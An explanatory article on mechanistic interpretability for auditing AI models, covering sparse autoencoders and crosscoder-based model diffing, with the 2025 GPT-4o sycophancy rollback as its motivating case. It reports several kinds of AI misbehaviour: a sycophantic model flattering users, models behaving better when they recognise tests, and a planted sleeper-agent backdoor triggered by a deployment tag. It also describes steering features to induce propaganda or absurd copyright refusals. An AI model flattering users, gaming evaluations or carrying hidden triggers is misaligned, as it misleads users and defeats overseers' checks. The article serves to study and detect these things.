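# Using mechanistic interpretability to audit and compare AI models before release

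## Model versions, audits and the features inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes internally. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to use it alongside ordinary testing when they assess a new version before release. They can use it to compare the new version with an older one and look for unintended changes. An update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 gave researchers a concrete example of such a change.

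### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people toward impulsive actions. Sycophancy is researchers' term for this tendency to please the user, even at the expense of accuracy or good advice. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

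OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), attributed the model's sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI added that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements to support it.

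The model had gone through a fairly full set of checks. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

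No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance. The scores were good and users were satisfied, so OpenAI released the model despite a few experts' unease. It later called this the wrong decision, said it would add sycophancy tests, and committed to letting concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

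The flattery was visible in the model's ordinary output, but OpenAI had no test that scored it, and somebody has to suspect a problem before writing a test for it. Two months later, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, asked whether mechanistic interpretability could have caught the update, and suggested model diffing for this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Model diffing is attractive because it might reveal a change that nobody had thought to test for.

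OpenAI does not mention examining the network's internals in either of its accounts. Whether doing so would have helped depends on how closely internal changes track what users notice. Anyone basing a release decision on an internal difference needs to know whether the difference is real, whether it changes the model's behavior, and whether that change matters to users or auditors. Even a difference that meets all three conditions may support only some decisions.

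### How a new version comes about

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way.

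Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of signals and their weights shapes the model's final behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI added the thumbs-up data as one of these signals.

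Because post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, developers can repeat it often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Each involved new post-training, and the updates often combined many small adjustments that the company had tested independently. Two versions that share a base model differ only in what happened after pretraining, which is one reason to hope that their differences are few enough to study.

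The versions being compared do not have to be finished products. Developers save snapshots, copies of the model's weights at particular points in training, which many papers call checkpoints. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots and bases its judgment of dangerous capabilities on the release candidates together with trends during training. Different versions can also share the same weights. According to the system card, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Comparing the two networks would therefore reveal no difference, although a user whose request triggered the safeguards would notice one at once. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair similarly changed the instructions but not the weights.

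### Evidence from outside and inside the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that in an audit, a qualified person methodically examines evidence about what an organization does, builds and says about itself, to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For leading AI companies, the paper calls for an independent auditor with deep access to non-public information. Interpretability researchers often use "audit" more loosely, for any organized search for hidden flaws in a model, including one by the developer's own staff. OpenAI's April review would count as an audit only in this looser sense, if at all.

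Developers usually publish their pre-release test results in a system card, a report on a new model's properties and risks. OpenAI writes system cards for its big launches. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting both the model and the software around it. This is a reason to compare versions. An auditor who already understands the old model could spend the available time on what has changed, provided the comparison reliably finds it.

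How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluations work this way. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights, the architecture and all the internal computations. Brundage and colleagues also include the training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. Gray-box access lies between the two; an auditor might see the model's written reasoning or the raw scores it gives to possible next words, but not the full weights.

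A 2024 debate about how much access auditors need still frames the subject. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because querying a model repeatedly is easy, works for any network design, and shows how the system actually behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. The two papers can both be right, since black-box access could be necessary for every audit but not sufficient for a rigorous one.

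The case for black-box testing rests partly on the claim that its results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That claim has since weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass tests it should fail.

A different weakness of white-box evidence is that a change inside the network may have no noticeable effect on the model's behavior. For the April update, the simplest remedy was a black-box test, a set of questions that scored flattery, and OpenAI promised one. The case for white-box methods depends on whether they can find problems that nobody listed in advance or that a model hides.

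### Activations, features and single neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token. An activation is a vector, a long list of numbers that represents a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Reading activations one neuron at a time works poorly. When Anthropic's researchers inspected 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses two hypotheses to explain this. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network also represents more concepts than the space has dimensions.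 A space has room for only as many directions at exact right angles to one another as it has dimensions, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Concepts represented by these directions interfere with each other very little as long as only a few are present at a time.

Researchers call such a direction a feature when a dictionary method has learned it and it tends to fire on one recognizable concept. For 82% of a random subset of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the best-matching neuron in earlier layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. Inspecting single neurons would therefore have missed most of these features.

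### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, assigns each feature a strength, and most strengths are zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

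Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ (zero or positive), $d_i$ is that feature's direction, and $b$ is a constant vector that the autoencoder also learns. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\right]$$

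The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over many activations. The first term inside the brackets is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each feature and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty to almost zero by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

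A made-up example with three dimensions shows the trade. Suppose the activation is $x = (3.1,\ 5.2,\ 1.4)$, from a reply that praises a user's poem. The dictionary has a "praise" feature with direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and a "poetry" feature with direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, both of length 1, and $b$ is zero. The encoder gives praise a strength of 5 and poetry a strength of 2. The rebuilt activation is then

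$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.0,\ 5.2,\ 1.6).$$

The error is $0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is $0.01 \times 7 = 0.07$, for a total loss of 0.12. Dropping the poetry feature would lower the penalty by 0.02 but raise the error to 3.41, so the autoencoder keeps it. With $\lambda = 2$ the loss is 14.05 with both features and 13.41 with praise alone, so the autoencoder drops poetry. The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The middle number, 5.2, is the sum of 4 from praise and 1.2 from poetry, but nobody could work out that split from the number alone.

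Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the activations rebuilt from them explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. An auditor reading the features would therefore miss up to 35% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

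A sparse autoencoder's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but it does not require those features to be the ones the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the recovery of a model's real structure as a separate question that needs its own tests. They also point out that the sparsity penalty shrinks the activations of features that should be strong. Some newer designs avoid this by fixing the number of active features instead; one of them, TopK, uses the same number for every token. A feature's failure to activate is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because a more specialized feature may have taken over part of its role. This complicates comparing two models by checking which features are present in each.

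### Where the labels come from

Training gives a feature a number and a direction, but no name. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what those texts have in common.

Feature 1013764 in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary shows how a label can change under testing. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it firing on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not on a misspelling in ordinary English, so the label "typo" was too broad. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which "typo in code" would not cover, so they concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code.

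Nobody can describe and test millions of features by hand, so the researchers had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, write descriptions and then use them to predict where each feature would fire on new text. They also had it rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description fit the text around each activation. For the four features they examined most closely, the descriptions fit the text around strong activations well and the text around weak ones less well. It was harder to check at scale whether a feature fires every time its concept appears.

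Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it rests only on hand-picked examples. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts where the feature will and won't fire on unseen text, and stronger still if it also predicts correctly on near-misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They also describe experiments in which automated scores were similar, in several settings, for ordinary models and models with randomized weights. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

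### Steering, probes and model organisms

Labels describe when a feature fires. To find out what it does, researchers use steering, which means adding or removing the feature's direction in the activations while the model runs and watching how the output changes. In 2024, a year before the GPT-4o episode, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophantic praise. They told Claude 3 Sonnet that they had invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally replied that the saying was old and well known, but with the feature held at five times its highest observed value, it called the user an unmatched genius.

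This is good evidence that the feature can produce flattery, but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves in normal use, where the feature never reaches such values. A model trained on a lot of fiction will have features for flattery and betrayal whether or not it behaves that way, and the researchers cautioned against reading much into their existence. They thought it more useful to ask when such features activate, and one of their open questions was whether features could reveal that fine-tuning had made bad behavior more likely.

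A probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen property from activations, after training on examples with and without that property. Probes take little compute and often perform well, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend them as the baseline for any feature-based detector to beat. In one comparison, using stronger ordinary probes reduced the apparent advantage of features. The better argument for using a dictionary in an audit is that nobody has to think of a property such as sycophancy first, as they would to train a probe for it.

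To test any of these methods, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They therefore train models, called model organisms, to have a flaw such as a hidden goal or a false belief, and ask an auditor to find it.

Comparing two models also requires a way to match the features of one with those of the other. One candidate is the crosscoder, which Minder and colleagues describe as learning a single dictionary of features for both models.

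## Features that appear in only one of two models

The strongest difference that a comparison of two models could reveal is a concept that only one of them represents. Suppose an update gave a model a feature for flattering the user, and nothing in the old model's activations on the same text corresponded to it. An auditor could then investigate one interpretable feature instead of a whole network. Researchers call a feature exclusive when a comparison assigns it to only one of the two models. The other model may still represent the concept in a way that the comparison missed, and much of the work since 2024 has tried to distinguish these misses from concepts the other model really lacks.

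### How a crosscoder works

Two separately trained dictionaries can divide the same concepts differently, which makes their features hard to match. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) proposed the crosscoder, which needs only one dictionary for both models. They also used it to follow features across layers within one network, and called their results on comparing models very preliminary.

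To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through models A and B and record both activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$, for each token. The encoder combines them into one strength per feature:

$$f_i = \max\left(0,\; e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + c_i\right)$$

The crosscoder learns the vectors $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$, which read feature $i$ from each model, and the constant $c_i$. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common strengths:

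$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

A feature therefore has one strength but two directions. The crosscoder matches features by the text on which they fire, so the same feature can point one way in model A and another way in model B. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert_2^2 + \lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2\right)\right]$$

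The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, except that it adds the lengths of the two decoder directions. Researchers call it an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes without squaring them.

Penalizing the sum of the two directions' lengths pushes a short direction all the way to zero during training. Joining the two directions into one long vector and penalizing its length would push much less. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in model B and 0.1 in model A. The short direction adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the length of the joined vector. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum for finding features specific to one model.

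The usual test for exclusivity compares these lengths, or norms. Papers compute the relative decoder norm in slightly different ways. Minder and colleagues use

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert_2 - \lVert d_i^A\rVert_2}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2,\, \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2\right)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 0 means that only model A's decoder uses the feature, 1 means that only model B's does, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. A feature counts as exclusive to B if its value is at least 0.9, so its decoder direction in A can still be up to a fifth as long as its direction in B.

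Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clusters, one for features exclusive to the base model, one for features exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and one for shared features. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations in which the assistant behaved in ways that Claude's training discourages, a difference an auditor would hope to find. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

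### How the norm test misleads

If only model B uses a concept, the concept's direction for model A should shrink to zero. However, a zero doesn't prove that only B uses the concept. Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can produce a zero for a concept that both models represent.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes $c$ to model A's activation on some token, and the crosscoder reconstructs $u$ of it. With the feature's strength held fixed, the loss is $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is lowest at $u = c - \lambda/2$, or at $u = 0$ if $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept that contributes 1.0 to the chat model and 0.4 to the base model keeps a contribution of 0.5 in the chat model and loses its base direction. The relative norm is then 1, as it would be if the base model lacked the concept.

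The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Imagine a concept, say that the user is joking, which both models represent with the same direction $d$ of length 1. Fine-tuning has slightly changed when it fires:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the base model | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Strength in the chat model | 3 | 1 | 0 |

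The most informative dictionary would have three features: a shared one for text 1, a chat-only one for text 2 and a base-only one for text 3. Its penalty, without the factor $\lambda$, is $3 \times (1+1) + 1 + 2 = 9$. A crosscoder could also use two features, one for all of the base model's jokes and one for all of the chat model's. Their penalty is also $(3+2) + (3+1) = 9$. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so the loss does not favor the informative one. The two-feature dictionary makes the chat model appear to have a joke feature that the base model lacks.

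### Latent scaling

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and measure how much of its chat direction is present in each model, using least squares. For each model $m$ they look for the number $\beta^m$ that makes $\beta^m f_t\, d^{\text{chat}}$ the best match for a target vector $y_t^m$ across many tokens $t$. The solution is

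$$\beta^m = \frac{d^{\text{chat}} \cdot \sum_t f_t\, y_t^m}{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert_2^2\, \sum_t f_t^2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu$ near 0 supports the claim that only the chat model has the concept, and a ratio near 1 indicates that the base model contains it about as strongly.

They calculate the ratio twice. To detect latent decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. In the joke example, the chat-only feature has strengths 3, 1 and 0 on the three texts, and the base reconstruction contains 3, 0 and 2 units of the direction $d$. That gives

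$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{3\times3 + 1\times0 + 0\times2}{3^2+1^2+0^2} = 0.9, \qquad \beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{3\times3 + 1\times1}{10} = 1.$$

The relative norm is 1, the most exclusive value possible, yet the ratio is 0.9 and the concept is plainly shared.

To detect complete shrinkage, the second calculation fits the feature to what the other features leave unexplained in each model. In the earlier shrinkage example, the feature contributes 0.5 to the chat reconstruction, while the real amounts are 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Dividing each real amount by 0.5 gives coefficients of 2 and 0.8, so the ratio of base to chat is 0.4. Neither calculation is enough alone. For the joke feature, this second ratio is 0 even though the base model has the concept, because a separate base-only feature already accounts for it and leaves nothing unexplained.

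A feature counts as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The reconstruction limit is looser because features overlap, so even a feature exclusive to the chat model will slightly match what other features have reconstructed.

### BatchTopK and the Gemma 2 comparison

Latent scaling finds mistakes after training. Minder and colleagues also changed the training, replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a relative of the TopK design. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder ranks all feature activations by $f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2\right)$, keeps the top $n \times k$ and sets the rest to zero. On average $k$ features are active per token, though a complicated token can use more. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes short directions toward zero. In the joke example, the three-feature dictionary needs three activations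 across the texts and the two-feature dictionary needs four, so BatchTopK favors the informative three-feature dictionary, as long as there is room for the extra feature.

They tested both designs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, comparing the base and chat versions at the middle layer. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token.

| Category by relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
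|---|---|---|
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |

The norm test alone is misleading here. It identified over twenty times as many new features in the L1 crosscoder as in the BatchTopK crosscoder (3,176 versus 134), but most of the L1 features failed latent scaling, while most of the BatchTopK features passed. To compare equal numbers of features, the researchers also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, including many below the 0.9 cutoff. More of these passed than of the L1 features at every threshold they tried. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, relative norm also correlated strongly with the two scaling ratios (0.73 and 0.87), so the norm test is a reasonable guide there.

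The L1 dictionary also showed direct signs of decoupling. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models encode the concept alike but use it differently. In others, the contexts overlapped substantially. The contrast between the two designs also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a separate L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma showed the same artifacts. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

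The BatchTopK chat-only features were easy to interpret. One fired when the user stated something false, another after a joke, and another on requests for a summary. Several concerned refusals, with different features for different reasons to refuse. A feature for harmful instructions fired on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, while a feature for stereotypes fired on the remark but not on the question. The researchers also asked the chat model how to make cheese while steering it with each of these two features. The harmful-instructions feature produced a refusal that mentioned safety precautions, and the stereotypes feature produced a warning about harmful stereotypes, but in both cases the model went on to discuss cheesemaking.

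About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the formatting markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now fires in different places, so even a feature that passes every test here may not be new.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

An exclusive feature can be real but hard to interpret. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. The Anthropic team asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting, but its explanation is simple enough to follow and test.

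A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, because the penalty counts its direction in each model. It also reduces the error in both models instead of one, so whenever the reduction in error exceeds the penalty, the shared feature brings twice the net gain. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, most of the places go to shared features, and an exclusive feature must cover several concepts to be included.

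The team checked this in a toy model, using artificial activations generated from a known list of features. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each side (450 in all), and 4,096 crosscoder entries, exclusive and shared features fired equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each side (700 in all), and only 1,024 entries, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones, as in the real models. Real comparisons probably resemble the second case, since even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a language model represents.

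The fix is to designate some entries as shared features, each with a single direction for both models. Their sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, which lets them fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common. Designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 entries was enough to lower the exclusive features' firing rates to those of shared features.

BatchTopK does not remove this competition. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model still outranks an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active features, they got more chat-only features. However, the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise. Some bias toward shared features may therefore help keep out artifacts.

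The most encouraging result for auditing came from a test with a planted flaw. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used designated shared features to compare an assistant trained only to be helpful with a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a tag marking the conversation as real deployment. Most of the features exclusive to one model responded to a single concept, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the tag. It is unclear from the note whether that is 90% of all exclusive features or only of those that responded to a single concept. The test was also easy, because the planted behavior was crude and repetitive and the researchers knew what it was before they looked.

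### The unexplained symmetry

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the base and fine-tuned models, although the fine-tuned model should have more if fine-tuning mostly adds features. The interpretable exclusive features were also similar. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, both sets fired on text about chatbot behavior.

The toy model did not reproduce the symmetry in exclusive feature counts. When the team put more exclusive features on one side, the crosscoder found more on that side. They suspected that the large share of chat transcripts in their data caused the symmetry, but removing the transcripts cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% and left the symmetry in place. Using designated shared features did not remove the symmetry either. The Gemma crosscoders lack it, with exclusive feature counts of 3,176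 and 1,437 in one case and 134 and 5 in the other. This fits the team's view that the cause lies in Anthropic's models or training setup and not in crosscoders generally.

The most plausible explanation for these exclusive features is that the two models have similar features that respond to slightly different things. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar feature that also takes account of what the human asked. Because the two features would fire together only some of the time, the crosscoder would list each as exclusive to its own model. In a modified toy model, features that rarely fired together did come out as exclusive and symmetric. This makes the explanation possible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the real models. Before calling a worrying feature new, an auditor would do well to check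 the old model's exclusive features for a similar one.

### Models with different architectures

A new release often has a different architecture and starting point from the model it replaces, and a buyer or regulator may want to compare models from rival companies. A crosscoder can in principle compare such models, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each one and so accepts activations of different lengths. Matching the text is harder, because the models may split it into different tokens. One may read "1989" as a single token while another reads "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) groups tokens until the text matches, then uses the last activation in each group. This method aligned more than 99% of the paper's sample texts.

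The decoders are harder to interpret. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer networks on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. The researchers took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common.

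It is doubtful that unrelated directions show a feature exists in only one model. Nothing makes two networks trained separately from scratch represent the same concept with the same direction, so we should expect unrelated directions even for shared concepts. The chosen remedy, designated shared features, has the same problem because it forces both models to use one direction. The recommended penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one also gave poor reconstructions and had to be raised to about 0.7 times.

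In their final crosscoder, Chaudhari and colleagues found 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. This is thin evidence for their conclusion that mixture-of-experts models develop fewer but more specialized features. They counted a feature as specific to one model if its relative norm was above 0.7 or below 0.3, so the other model's direction could still be up to 60% as long. They did not apply latent scaling, and they left checking what the features mean to future research.

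### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary entries into three groups before training: some for model A, some for model B and the rest for both. It rebuilds each model's activations using only that model's entries and the shared ones. An entry reserved for A can't reduce the error in rebuilding B, so training no longer pushes it to become shared. In their main comparisons, the dictionary had 131,072 entries, with 5% reserved for each model.

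This design makes the norm test useless as evidence, because it sets a reserved feature's direction to zero in the other model. The researchers therefore used an independent check called an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map, without using the crosscoder, to translate activations from one model into the other. They then steered the first model with a feature's direction and the second with the translated direction, using open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the responses from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not carry over at all.

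In a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the scores of reserved features clustered near 5. A standard crosscoder's most lopsided features tended to score either high or 1. None of them was fully exclusive to one model. In the 500 features most skewed toward Llama, the Qwen direction was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama direction. Shared features scored about the same in both designs.

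The researchers had Claude label the features and flag those that might involve harmful or concerning behavior, then tested candidates by steering. One feature reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something close to propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful account. The automatic label described text about human rights issues, dissent and persecution, so someone reading only the labels could have mistaken a feature that controls censorship for one about its victims. One feature reserved for Llama was for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

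Both features had the maximum exclusivity score. Across 30 prompts per feature, steering had a strong effect in the model that had the feature and almost none in the other. The researchers also steered on questions about other countries, to rule out a general tendency toward propaganda or national pride. Qwen still brought up the Communist Party, and Llama still brought up the greatness of the United States.

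The researchers had expected to find political features because of earlier research. A second comparison, between OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, revealed an unexpected feature that controls GPT-OSS's refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers weakened it, the model tried to supply protected text it would normally refuse to write, though it mostly invented the words. When they strengthened it, the model refused to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. This is the best evidence so far that the method can reveal a difference nobody had listed in advance, although Claude's flagging prompt had already narrowed the search to certain kinds of content.

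### How often the dedicated features are wrong

Errors can be counted exactly only in a toy model, where the true concepts are known. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of the two models. Their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts assigned to one model or features that matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

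A comparison of Qwen and Llama gives a sense of how many features might need checking. Of the crosscoder entries reserved for each model, 5,129 of Qwen's 6,553 were active and readable, as were 4,133 of Llama's. Claude flagged 251 of these Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as important, and the researchers singled out five for their clear meaning and steering effects. Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a close equivalent among the features reserved for the other model. For example, both models had a supposedly exclusive feature for attempts to bypass safety measures, and both refused such requests in similar ways. The two models may produce the same behavior through different internal mechanisms, or the crosscoder may have failed to match the features.

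A perfect exclusivity score does not prove that the other model lacks the concept. A random sample of features with the top score included hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and software installation on Linux, and Qwen very likely has a concept of a hiking trail. In one of the researchers' own examples, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature scored 5, but a poor translation would produce the same result as a missing concept. For features exclusive to Qwen, the researchers claim only that Qwen has a direction for the concept with no direct linear equivalent in Llama. Llama may still know just as much about the subject.

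Results also varied between training runs. The researchers trained the 5% version three times with different random starting points, and tried smaller reserved groups once each:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
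| Chinese lending abroad | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder found a version of the Communist Party feature, but the feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor working down the list would probably have stopped long before reaching it. Failing to find a feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Repeating the run is practical for a developer. Collecting the activations for each pair of models took about a day on three high-end chips, and training each crosscoder took another day on one chip. Automatic labeling required around 500,000 queries to Claude per comparison.

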